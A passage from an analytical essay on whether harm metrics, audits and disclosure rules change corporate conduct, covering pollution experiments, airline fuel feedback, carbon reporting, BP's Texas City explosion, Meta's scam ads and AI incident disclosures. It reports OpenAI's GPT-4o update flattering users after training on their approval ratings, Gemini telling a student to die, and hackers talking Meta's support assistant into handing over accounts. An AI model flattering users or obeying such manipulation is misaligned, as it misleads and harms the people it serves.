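Officials might have shifted inspections from other companies to those that drew complaints, a form of leakage. To check, the researchers assigned 95% of companies to receive complaints in some cities and 70% in others. If inspections had only shifted, companies outside the complaint groups should have polluted more in the 95% cities than in the 70% cities, but they showed no significant increase. Sulphur dioxide in the air was about 3.5% lower in the 95% cities, though this difference is significant only at the 10% level.

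The experiment is evidence that attention can prompt a regulator to respond and that the response can change a company's conduct. But officials may have responded for reasons specific to China. In a country where protests are routine, they probably wouldn't inspect a factory because a post got ten likes. Some evidence suggests that publicity can have lasting effects within China. Buntaine (2025), announcing a multi-year follow-up to a separate randomised trial in *new paper*, reports that cities encouraged by publicity to become more transparent carried out more inspections, had fewer violations and had cleaner air.

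### Feedback and targets for airline captains

Outside pressure has to reach the people whose decisions cause or prevent the harm. Gosnell, List and Metcalfe (2020), in *The impact of management practices on employee productivity*, studied this last step at the airline Virgin Atlantic, where captains have a good deal of freedom over how much fuel they use. Fuel use determines both costs and carbon dioxide emissions.

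The team's working paper, *A new approach to an age-old problem* (2017), describes an eight-month experiment in 2014 with 335 captains. The researchers used flight data to measure whether each captain loaded the right amount of fuel, flew efficiently and taxied efficiently after landing. Scoring the accuracy of fuel loading was a good choice, because rewarding captains for loading as little as possible could have encouraged them to fly with too little.

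The airline told every captain that it was measuring these three things. One group got no further information. Another got feedback on their own recent performance, and a third got feedback and personal targets. The last group got feedback and targets, plus a donation to a charity of their choice if they met the targets. Physics Today's *Virgin Atlantic used psychological tricks to reduce pilots fuel use* puts the donation at £10 a month.

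| Compared with captains who were only measured | Fuel loading | Flying | Taxiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | No improvement | No improvement | Improved |
| Feedback and targets | No improvement | Improved | Improved |
| Feedback, targets and donations | Improved | Improved | Improved |

Where captains improved, they took the fuel-efficient action 1 to 10 percentage points more often. Captains given targets as well as feedback improved significantly more than those given feedback alone. Only the group with donations improved at fuel loading, but the researchers detected no difference between that group and the one with targets but no donations, so the donations may have added nothing. Feedback by itself improved only taxiing, the easiest of the three behaviours to change. A company that shows its staff a harm figure without a target may therefore get only the easy improvements.

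The largest reported gain was among captains who were told only that the airline was measuring them. They flew and taxied efficiently almost 50% more often than before the experiment, which Gosnell and colleagues estimate saved more than 7,700 tons of fuel, worth $6.1 million. But this is a before-and-after comparison, because the airline's policies ruled out a control group that didn't know about the measurement. Anything else that changed in early 2014 could have contributed. The captains had shown no upward trend beforehand, which makes the result more believable, but the comparison still isn't randomised. They may also have been responding less to being watched than to learning that the airline cared about fuel.

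Measurement alone seemed to work for the captains but not at American factories. One plausible reason is that each captain knew the figures were about his or her own flights and could do better on the next one, while a factory's annual emissions depend on many people's decisions.

When the experiment ended, captains who had received feedback or targets no longer did better than the others at loading fuel and flying, though they kept some of their advantage in taxiing. All the captains still performed better than before the experiment, but the targets mostly worked only while the airline kept sending them.

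The airline also had an easier problem than most companies with a harm metric. Fuel makes up about a third of an average airline's operating costs, so burning less raised profits as well as cutting emissions. The experiment can't show what captains or their managers would have done if improving the metric had required cancelling flights. Reducing injuries in a mine or delaying the release of a dangerous AI model may mean giving up revenue in that way.

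### From factories and cockpits to AI laboratories

The first obstacle to repeating these experiments with AI companies is that serious AI incidents are rare and frontier developers are few. Suppose ten developers each have two critical safety incidents a year, and a lottery puts five of them under a rule that halves that number. The expected totals after a year are ten incidents without the rule and five with it. Numbers this small vary so much by chance that the difference would be statistically significant at most about a quarter of the time. The Chinese experiment could detect changes in rare violations because it followed nearly 25,000 companies every day.

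A longer experiment would help only if the developers stayed comparable in the meantime, and AI models change much faster than textile mills.

Measurement is a harder problem. In Gujarat, a second engineer could put the same instrument in the same chimney ten days later to check whether the auditor had told the truth. An AI incident may never happen again, and two competent reviewers of the same logs may disagree about whether it met the legal definition. Rechecking reported incidents also can't show how many the company's monitoring missed. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which the overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. That could work for AI monitoring, because a tester who stages an event knows what should be reported.

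AI audits would also need a different kind of auditor. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and each visit took about a day. An assessor embedded in an AI company might need months to understand its systems, and few people are qualified to do the job. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. A longer assignment gives the auditor more time to become friendly with the client, which makes independent pay and re-checks more important.

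The Chinese result carries over only to settings where outsiders can see a violation. The volunteers could compare a published reading with a published limit, but they couldn't have complained about an incident report that only a state agency had read.

The direction of the Gujarat result probably carries over to AI companies. An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to please it whether the client makes cloth or AI models, and Duflo and colleagues believe that every market for outside audits has this problem. The size of the effect is less certain to carry over, because they warn that even their findings on factories may not apply to other industries or countries.

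The airline's method may be the easiest to copy. A large AI developer has many teams and logs many minor events, such as safety alerts awaiting investigation. It could randomly choose half of its teams, give them their own figures and a target for clearing alerts, and compare them with the rest within months. Someone outside the teams would need to reopen a random sample of closed alerts to guard against teams closing them without investigating.

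## What managers say and what internal records show

An experiment can show that a figure changed what a company did without showing who read it or what they gave up because of it. To find that out, researchers can ask the managers or read what they wrote to one another at the time.

### Interviews on the UK carbon rule

In 2015, 18 of 20 managers interviewed about the UK's 2013 carbon reporting rule did not think it had changed management practices or decisions. *Will mandatory carbon reporting drive change?* (Ponting and Sullivan, 2016) describes the interviews, which took place at 20 companies, 14 of them among the 100 largest on the London Stock Exchange. The interviewees were 12 sustainability directors or managers, seven senior finance or legal officers and one chief executive.

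The rule changed how companies handled emissions figures, but hardly any interviewees could point to a decision that came out differently because of it. Half said their company had strengthened its checks on emissions data, and three said the rule had helped justify spending on better data systems. Nine said senior managers had become more aware of emissions, mainly because the figures now appeared in the annual report.

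That is hard to reconcile with the natural experiments, which put the fall in emissions at between 8% and 16%. Ponting and Sullivan warn that their sample is small, and by chance it could underrepresent a sizeable minority of companies that changed their decisions. If a quarter of all companies under the rule had done so, a random sample of 20 would include two or fewer of them about 9% of the time. But that quarter would have had to cut emissions by about a third each to produce an average fall of even 8%. If half of all companies had changed their decisions, the chance of finding two or fewer would be about one in 5,000. A larger study, Tang and Demeritt's *Climate change and mandatory carbon reporting* (2017), combined 60 interviews with the reports of 176 large companies and also found limited evidence that carbon reporting was driving substantial cuts.

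The interviews may have come too early. Most of the companies had reported under the rule only once, while the study by Downar and colleagues covers several years after the rule. This probably explains some of the gap. But a cut that shows up in 2016 often starts with a decision a year or two earlier, and most interviewees had not noticed any such decisions.

Their explanation was that nearly all of their companies had experience reporting emissions, so senior managers thought the rule merely formalised what they already did. If that were right, the measured fall should have come from companies that had never reported before, but the voluntary reporters Grewal studied also cut their emissions.

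A better explanation is that the two kinds of study describe different companies. Seven of Ponting and Sullivan's interviewees called their emissions financially immaterial, which a bank could truthfully say about its offices. Downar and colleagues' estimate comes entirely from plants in the EU's carbon market, where emissions cost money. They also note that Grewal found larger cuts at companies with relatively high emissions before the rule. Tang and Demeritt found that how much reporting mattered to a company's profits depended partly on how much energy it used. A company with 40 plants also appears 40 times in a study of plants but only once in an interview study. Most companies could therefore have changed nothing while a few heavy emitters changed enough to produce a measurable fall in emissions.

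The interviewees may also have missed some changes. *Carbon reporting regulation*, another study of the UK rule, found much larger reductions at companies that had climate policies. If the rule only sped up an existing programme, a sustainability director could honestly say that management practices hadn't changed. But this can't explain very much if Jouvenot and Krueger are right that companies made costly operational changes, because somebody senior normally has to approve those.

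The studies themselves give reasons to think that the published estimates are somewhat too high, and the interviews add another. Both kinds of evidence would fit reasonably well with a fall of a few per cent, concentrated in heavy industry, but would be very hard to reconcile with a fall of 16% across listed companies in general.

The interviews are more damaging to Downar and colleagues' suggestion that emissions fell because the rule exposed heavy emitters to public shaming. Of the 20 interviewees, 18 said that interest from outsiders hadn't changed, and half had concluded that investors, analysts and campaigners didn't care about their company's carbon footprint. Companies may have cut emissions because they feared attention that never came, or because they were watching their competitors. Ponting and Sullivan conclude that governments need to go well beyond reporting and set a meaningful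 price for carbon.

### New Zealand's climate reports

The UK interviews are more than a decade old and are about a rule on one set of figures. New Zealand has since become the first country to require comprehensive climate reports, which cover a company's governance, strategy and risk management as well as its emissions. The law took effect for financial years starting in 2023 and applied to about 170 large companies, banks, insurers and fund managers.

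Gehricke, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Aotearoa New Zealand Climate Related Disclosure Framework*, surveyed 70 respondents before the first mandatory reports and 48 in 2025. They also interviewed people at 20 organisations in the first round and 18 in the second. In 2025 they asked respondents to rate the framework's effect on their organisation from 0 (none) to 10 (significant).

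| Area | Average score in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Disclosure practices and transparency | 6.7 |
| Considering climate in decisions, such as strategy and investment | 5.2 |
| Carbon reduction initiatives | 4.6 |
| More sustainable business practices | 3.7 |

Managers reported the largest effect on disclosure and the smallest on practice, as a sceptic would predict. But Gehricke and colleagues had expected a wider gap between disclosure and the rest, and they interpret the middling scores as a sign of notable influence on decisions. That interpretation seems generous, because a manager can give a score of 5 out of 10 without having any particular decision in mind.

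The respondents were also probably keener on the framework than the average company. The External Reporting Board, which sets the standards, paid for the evaluation and helped recruit participants. During the second survey, the government announced that it would raise the threshold for listed companies from NZ$60 million to NZ$1 billion and exempt managed investment schemes. Together, these changes would release more than half of the organisations from the law, and some of them told the researchers that this made them reluctant to answer. The 2025 scores also cannot be compared with those from the first survey, because only organisations that were already reporting voluntarily answered the question then.

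Interviewees said that boards were paying closer attention to climate risk and that departments that had rarely worked together were now doing so. By 2025, some said the framework was helping them argue internally for climate projects, which is closer to a changed decision than anything most of the British interviewees described. Organisations with few staff tended to aim for bare compliance and rely on consultants. Respondents in New Zealand, especially investors, also complained of little demand for their reports.

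Gehricke and colleagues then tested for an effect on emissions and found that companies with broader or more detailed reports did not have lower emission intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) the following year. The researchers reasonably point out that replacing equipment takes years, so an effect may not be visible yet. The test also compares companies by the quality of their reports and includes none outside the law, so it provides little evidence for or against an effect of the mandate itself.

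Fund managers can respond faster, because they only need to sell shares. *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose* (Gehricke, Leippold and colleagues, 2025) found that fund managers under the law reduced the carbon intensity of their portfolios relative to other managers. This change may not have reduced any harm, because when a fund sells its shares in a cement company, another investor buys them and the company keeps running its kiln.

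### Pay tied to ESG metrics

If managers see a harm figure and don't change what they do, an obvious remedy is to tie their pay to it. In *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance*, Cohen, Kadach and colleagues (2023) found that the share of companies in their international sample with ESG metrics in executive pay rose from 1% in 2011 to 38% in 2021.

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, two legal scholars, think tying executive pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) metrics is mostly a mistake. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), they found that just over half the companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American companies, used these metrics in their chief executive's pay. They object that the metrics usually cover only a small part of what matters to staff, customers or neighbours, so executives may neglect the rest. They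 also object that most companies disclosed too little for an outsider to tell whether the goals were demanding, so a friendly board could use an ESG bonus to raise an executive's pay while appearing virtuous.

Later evidence on how often executives hit these targets gives that suspicion some support. Badawi and Bartlett (2024), in *ESG Overperformance?*, found that large American companies missed all of their ESG targets about 2% of the time and all of their financial targets about 22% of the time. The most likely reason is that boards set easier or vaguer ESG targets. Some of the gap could also arise because a company with more targets is less likely to miss every one. For example, if companies miss each target half the time, independently of the others, a company with one target misses all of its targets 50% of the time, while a company with three does so 12.5% of the time.

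The pay that depends on safety is also often small compared with the rest of an executive's wealth. Suppose a chief executive earns $10 million a year, of which 3% depends on safety, and owns $50 million of the company's shares. She would lose $300,000 by missing the safety target completely, but $500,000 if a safety programme lowered the share price by 1%.

Defenders reply that the bonus is meant to direct attention, which doesn't take much money. Once injuries are in the bonus plan, someone has to measure them, the board has to look at the result, and an executive who misses the target has to explain why. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) studied social criteria in executive pay at large American companies. They argue that these criteria draw managers' attention to groups they would otherwise overlook, and they found that companies that adopted them later reduced their emissions. Cohen and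 colleagues also found that ESG outcomes improved after adoption.

These improvements are encouraging, but the pay may not have caused them. A board may put an emissions target in the bonus plan because it has already decided to cut emissions, in which case emissions would have fallen without the target.

### The injury rate at Texas City

Interviewees forget things, and they have reasons to describe their employer kindly. Documents that people wrote before they knew how a decision would turn out are better evidence. But outsiders usually read such documents only after a disaster, a leak or a public embarrassment, so the cases we know about are a biased sample. Suppose managers act on a bad safety figure in 90 decisions out of 100 and ignore it in the other ten, and an accident follows five of those ten. Investigators will examine only those five decisions, and will find that managers put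 money ahead of safety in all of them. We can learn from such cases how a harm metric fails inside a company, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180. Operators restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and caught fire. In *Refinery Explosion and Fire*, the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (2007) found that the refinery's recordable injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history and about a third of the industry average. Three workers died there that year, but the rate counts a death as one injury, the same as a broken wrist.

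Refinery managers and BP's executives had to decide how much to spend on an old plant in poor repair, and both saw the injury rate. BP set a target of cutting budgets by 25% in 1999 and another 25% for 2005. The injury rate gave managers and executives no reason to hesitate over the cuts, but other information did. The vent system had released flammable vapour several times in the previous decade, and a survey shortly before the explosion found that many workers feared a fatal accident. The site's bonus scheme gave much more weight to costs than to safety, which it measured by the injury rate. BP put costs first, and the injury rate, the one safety number everybody watched, made that easier to defend.

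The rate was probably accurate for what it covered. It mostly reflected slips, cuts and falls, which a company can reduce with better boots and handrails. Explosions have other causes, such as corroded pipes and broken level gauges, so a site can get better at preventing falls while its pipes get worse.

Counting explosions instead wouldn't have helped much, because they are rare. A refinery with a 2% chance of a major explosion each year has an 82% chance of getting through a decade without one. If neglect triples the risk to 6% a year, it still has a 54% chance of avoiding an explosion for a decade, and if it does, its managers may well take that as proof that the budget cuts were safe.

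Safety engineers therefore distinguish lagging indicators from leading ones. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as injuries or spills. Leading indicators measure the state of the safeguards meant to prevent that harm, such as the share of safety valves overdue for inspection or the number of times a tower filled above its safe level. Leading indicators can change every week, long before anyone is hurt.

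Leading indicators are fairly easy to fake, because a supervisor can tick off an inspection that nobody carried out. They can also measure the wrong safeguard. If the valves pass every inspection but the real danger is an untrained night shift, the company scores well while the danger remains, which is an example of means–ends decoupling. A company also needs the lagging count to find out whether its leading indicators predict anything.

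Investigators also looked at sites that had not exploded, which reduces the problem of selection bias. An independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined all five of BP's American refineries. It concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates at the refineries for a sign of acceptable process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases).

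### Meta's scam advertisements

BP lacked a good measure of its worst risk. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, did have detailed estimates of the harm from scam ads and often decided against acting on them, according to internal documents that Reuters described in late 2025 (the Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Staff estimated that Meta's platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. They also projected that about 10% of the company's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the revenue estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure.

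In October 2024 executives presented Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, with a plan to concentrate on countries where the company expected regulators to act soon, which they called a moderate approach. The executives then decided to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and to 5.8% in 2027. The metric thus led to a target, but meeting it would still leave the share at more than half its original level after three years. The figures had less influence on other decisions.

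| What staff had found | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A new team had cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from China in six months | Whether to keep the team | Meta disbanded it, and the share was back at about 16% by mid-2025 |
| 800 Chinese ad accounts had brought in $28 million from banned ads in a month, mostly through partner agencies with special protections | Whether to punish the agencies | Staff rejected this because "the revenue impact is too high", and proposed closing accounts worth $2.8 million a month |
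| Checking advertisers' identities had cut scam ads by up to 29% in places that required it | Whether to check every advertiser worldwide | Meta decided to do so only where the law required it |

Meta disputes much of this. Stone said that the China team was always temporary, that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, and that the figures for the 800 accounts weren't final. He also said identity checks were only one of many useful measures. The documents are a selection and don't explain every decision. For instance, Reuters couldn't find out exactly what part Zuckerberg played in ending the China team.

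The internal records are unusually clear about money, however. Meta estimated that checking every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue. In a November 2024 document, it put its income from scam ads with "higher legal risk" at $3.5 billion every six months and concluded that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. In another document, it anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. In the model of real and cosmetic effort, the reward for improvement, *r*, was too small to justify the expense.

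The documents also describe a limit on the team that vetted suspicious advertisers. In the first half of 2025, it wasn't allowed to take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said the number came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. A decision trigger is a value fixed in advance at which someone must act. If the limit worked as the documents suggest, it was the reverse, because the safety staff had to stop acting when they reached it.

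Regulators used a different measure. In 2024 Japanese officials were judging how well Meta was tackling scams by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms that it has run since 2018. Meta feared that they would require it to verify all advertisers. Its staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They described the aim as making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". After a few months, the staff went four days without finding any ads that looked fraudulent. A Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan didn't impose the requirement. Meta added the method to what it called its "general global playbook".

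Stone replied that this isn't misleading, because an ad that staff remove from the library also disappears from the platforms. He is right about the removals, and each one probably protected someone, but his reply doesn't address whether the search results misled regulators. Suppose a country has 10,000 scam ads and the regulator's usual searches find 200 of them. If the company deletes those 200, the regulator sees a fall of 100% when the real fall is 2%. Meta's staff wrote of managing the "prevalence perception" of scams. A regulator could have avoided the problem by drawing a random sample of ads that the company couldn't predict.

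Meta rushed to comply in Taiwan, where the consequences were larger. In 2024 Taiwan required platforms to verify all advertisers and, according to Meta's staff, threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan. Taiwan's digital ministry says investment scam ads have since fallen by 96%, but it introduced other measures at the same time, including its own AI system for scanning ads.

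Some of the harm moved abroad. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often in other countries. Meta's analysts wrote in an internal document that this recovered revenue and that the harm would move in the same way. They recorded this leakage directly, whereas Yang and colleagues had to infer leakage between power plants from statistics.

Some further changes came after the documents were publicized. Meta (2026) announced in March that it wanted verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%, with the rest coming from low-risk businesses. The leak may have sped up this shift, but it can't be the only cause, because the verified share had already risen from 55% in 2024. This share also measures a safeguard rather than how many people lost money.

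Meta still faces lawsuits over scam ads, including one that Rhode Island filed in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (MediaPost, 2026) quotes Meta's argument in an earlier case that its terms of service "do not promise that Meta will accomplish the impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content. It would be unreasonable to demand zero scams, but the internal documents concern reductions that Meta's staff had shown to be possible.

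### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Within days OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which is a rare inside description of a release decision. The company chose what to include, but much of it is unflattering.

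Before the release, the model did well on offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of questions. It also did well in A/B tests, in which a small group of users tried the new version and OpenAI tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences and how they used it. But some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them specifically flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process, although researchers at the company were working on related problems.

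OpenAI says it could either withhold the update based on a few subjective doubts or release it based on the numbers. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

The numbers were less independent of the model's training than they looked. The update included training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI thinks this weakened the part of the training that had been limiting sycophancy. The company trained the model to win users' approval and then relied partly on that approval to decide whether to release it, which is an example of Goodhart's law within a single product cycle. A/B tests of this kind were almost bound to miss the problem because the users being flattered liked it.

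As at Texas City, a good score on one measure reassured people about a risk that nobody was measuring. The testers' unease was a kind of leading indicator, but OpenAI had no rule for how much weight to give it against a favourable number. The big difference from Texas City is that OpenAI could reverse its decision quickly. It finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began restoring the old version on Monday. A refinery can't undo an accident this way, and neither can an AI developer if severe harm happens over the weekend.

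OpenAI then changed its release rules. Its safety tests could already block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. It had used tests for problems such as deception and hallucination (confident false statements) mainly to track progress. The company said these problems, or concerns about a model's reliability or personality, could now stop a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early trial with volunteers.

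No law required OpenAI's change in procedure, yet it was more specific than any that most of the British or New Zealand interviewees could name after a reporting mandate. But OpenAI made it after a public failure had shown which metric was missing. The new rules also left much to judgement. OpenAI's announcement set no score at which a launch must stop and named nobody who must stop it, so if the metrics were good and only a few testers were uneasy, managers could still decide to go ahead.

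## AI companies' disclosures compared with the harms that occurred

OpenAI's account of its sycophantic update is unusual because AI companies seldom publish accounts of their internal failures. But journalists, campaigners and researchers record many of the harms that AI systems cause, and anyone can compare those records with what the companies published. The comparison shows which harms a disclosure rule covers, but not whether companies that disclose more do less harm. To find that out, researchers would have to track the harm itself.

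### Matching incidents to securities filings

Few laws require companies to tell the public about harm from AI. Frontier developers' incident reports, for instance, go to state authorities. Securities regulation is an exception, because companies registered with the SEC must describe financially material risks, including those from AI, in the "risk factors" section of their filings. They can be liable for misleading statements.

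In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared these filings with recorded incidents. From three public databases, they collected 9,001 incidents between 2016 and September 2026 in which an AI system had directly or indirectly caused harm, along with 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They then excluded 6,771 incidents that involved no company registered with the SEC. This leaves a serious gap, because the databases link OpenAI, which the study had to leave out as a private company, to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The final sample was 1,901 incidents for which a company had filed an annual report beforehand and another periodic report afterwards.

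The researchers matched incidents to filings by type of risk, because a company can't name a specific accident before it happens. They used an existing list of 24 types, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud. A language model assigned a type to each incident and to each passage in the filings that described a risk from AI. Its labels agreed closely with a human's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. The researchers then sorted the incidents into four categories, based on whether the company had named that type of risk before the incident and whether it did so in its next filing.

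| | Named afterwards | Not named afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Named beforehand | Covered: 845 (44.5%) | Dropped: 7 (0.4%) |
| Not named beforehand | Eventually disclosed: 99 (5.2%) | Missed: 950 (50.0%) |

Two Alphabet incidents from November 2024 show how harms are classed as covered or missed by a company's disclosures. In the first, a student wanted help with coursework, and Google's Gemini chatbot told the student to die. Alphabet had told investors in a January 2024 filing that its AI work might create risks related to "harmful content", and it repeated the phrase in its February 2025 filing, so the incident counts as covered. In the second, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, which threatened their income. Alphabet didn't name a matching type of risk in either filing, so that incident counts as missed.

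An incident could count as covered even if the company's disclosure was vague. In the Gemini case, the phrase about harmful content was one item in a list, and Alphabet's only later change to the list was to add an unrelated legal risk. Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models check 94 covered incidents. Each model classified 89 of them as cases where the company had described the right kind of harm, but nearly half of those descriptions were about the company's AI in general. For example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot made things up in long conversations, and this counted as covered because Microsoft had written that "AI algorithms may be flawed." A stricter standard would have counted fewer incidents as covered, so investors could have read about well below half of the harms in any useful detail.

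Companies also rarely changed their warnings after something went wrong. In 45% of the covered cases they left the passage unchanged, and in another 44% they made changes that added nothing about the risk. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents, about 1%, led a company to rewrite the passage to refer to the product, technology or harm involved. Companies reported another 33 incidents themselves.

In April 2026, hackers talked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts. Meta had warned in January that its AI projects "may introduce additional risks and vulnerabilities". In its next filing, less than two weeks after the hacking began, it changed "may introduce" to "have introduced" but did not acknowledge the account takeovers.

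### Harms that nobody can sue over

The companies' filings covered some kinds of harm much more than others. They covered the risk type of 67% of the 796 system failures, which are errors, malfunctions and attacks on AI systems. They covered the risk type of only 2% of the 169 incidents of what the study calls social system harms, meaning disinformation and mass surveillance, damage to the public's shared information, and the concentration of power.

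Allmendinger and colleagues think the difference depends on whether a victim can hold the company liable. Someone injured by a faulty driver-assistance system can sue the carmaker, and someone whose data leaks can complain to a regulator, but no particular person has a claim when a country's news gets less reliable. Discrimination and privacy incidents fit this explanation fairly well, since their victims sometimes have a claim, and companies had disclosed the risk in fewer than half of those cases.

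Fraud fits this pattern too. Companies missed 42% of these incidents, many of which involved strangers using AI to cheat people on a platform. The victims lose the money, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. Meta's internal documents on scam advertisements showed that a company can estimate such a harm in detail and also calculate that any penalty will cost less than preventing it.

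Even when companies described AI failures, they usually named only themselves as harmed. This was true of the relevant passages for 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in the study's broad group for AI safety and failures.

A company can leave a harm out of its annual report without breaking the law. In December 2018, a machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon named no harm from AI in its annual reports immediately before and after the accident. An investor in a company of that size could reasonably regard the accident as trivial. Financial materiality depends on the size of the company as well as the size of the harm, so a small company may have to disclose an injury that a much larger one could omit.

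The 2% figure is less reliable than the general pattern because it depends on how finely the researchers sorted the risks. They repeated the matching with seven broad groups instead of 24 types, and then counted an incident as disclosed if the company had named any harm from AI.

| Matching rule | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same one of 24 types | 50% | 33% | 98% |
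| Same one of 7 groups | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

The researchers have good reason to prefer the 24 types, because under the seven groups a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers counts as a warning about damage to a whole society's information. Still, the gap between the two kinds of harm shrinks from 65 percentage points to 25 and then to 13 as the rule changes, so the 98% figure deserves little weight. Under every rule, companies missed social system harms more often than system failures. The gap also appears within single companies. Alphabet had disclosed the risk beforehand for 66% of its system failures and for none of its social system harms.

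The method could also understate how much companies disclosed, because the study examined only passages that named AI or an AI technique. If a company warned that changes to its search rankings might hurt publishers but didn't call the ranking system AI, the study would have counted this as no disclosure. This could matter for cases like the Turkish one.

It is also unclear whether the missed harms cost the companies nothing. The data cover disclosures but not costs, so some companies may have left out harms that were expensive enough to report. The contrast with discrimination and privacy makes this less likely, but linking the incidents to fines, lawsuits and share prices would be a better test.

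The study contains very little about companies' conduct. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after one of its robotaxis was involved in an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to regulators, courts and the press rather than to securities filings. Whether or how long a company disclosed a harm does not show whether the company fixed it.

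### When a warning becomes routine

In their disclosures, companies missed 68% of the incidents that occurred in 2022, but only 26% of those in the first six months of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of companies in the study that named any harm from AI rose from 13% to 57%. Almost none of the improvement was in social system harms, of which companies have missed 96% since the start of 2024.

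But the timing suggests that companies were reacting more to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 than to their own incidents or one another's disclosures. Microsoft had named five types of risk in 2018, yet at the end of 2022 no more than 5% of companies named any given one of them. More than a quarter of companies' first mentions of a type of risk came from January to March 2024, when companies filed their first full set of annual reports after the release. Only 6% of all first mentions came within a year of an incident of the same type at the same company.

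Something similar happened with cybersecurity. According to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite, companies that warned investors about cyber risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011 on disclosing these risks, companies began to include the warnings whether or not they were especially exposed, and the link with later breaches weakened.

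Suppose 20 companies out of 100 have poor security and each has a 30% chance of a breach in a given year, while the other 80 each have a 5% chance. If only the 20 warn investors, a company with a warning is six times as likely to suffer a breach as one without. If all 100 then include the same warning on their lawyers' advice, the expected number of breaches is still ten, but investors can no longer use the warnings to tell which companies are at higher risk. Every breach would now be one the company had warned about, so judging disclosures only by that share would make them look very successful.

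Companies' warnings about AI probably predict incidents less well than they used to, though nobody has yet tested this. A company could name all 24 types of risk in one paragraph, and any later incident would then match a risk it had disclosed.

Reports of actual events may match the harms more closely, because a company has to say that something happened. Since 2023 the SEC has required companies to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) says that this rule, combined with strong enforcement, "seems to have worked". It says companies now disclose incidents faster and more comparably, and appear to be spending more on the problem. However, the paper is arguing for a similar rule for AI, and it does not estimate whether breaches became rarer. The rule it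 proposes would cover incidents that matter to investors, so it would probably miss the Turkish news sites too.

### What companies publish elsewhere

Strauss and colleagues also looked at how companies already use current reports, the short filings in which a US-listed company announces important events between its regular reports. They found 7,856 that mentioned AI, filed by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Of the filings a language model could read, it classified about two thirds as good news, and risks rarely appeared. Most of the filings announced things like partnerships, licences and financial results. The largest technology companies rarely used the form for AI. Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet each filed between 9 and 14 reports that mentioned it in almost three years.

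Companies might say more about harm in documents that aren't written for investors. *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, written by Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell for the non-profit Partnership on AI, reviewed the latest financial, sustainability and AI reports available in July 2025 from 25 technology companies and 25 other companies.

| Topic | Companies that covered it |
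|---|---|
| Breaking laws or being held liable | 84% |
| Cybersecurity and system failures | 80% |
| Bias and discrimination | 64% |
| Effects on jobs | 32% |
| Environmental harm | 30% |
| National or global security | 6% |

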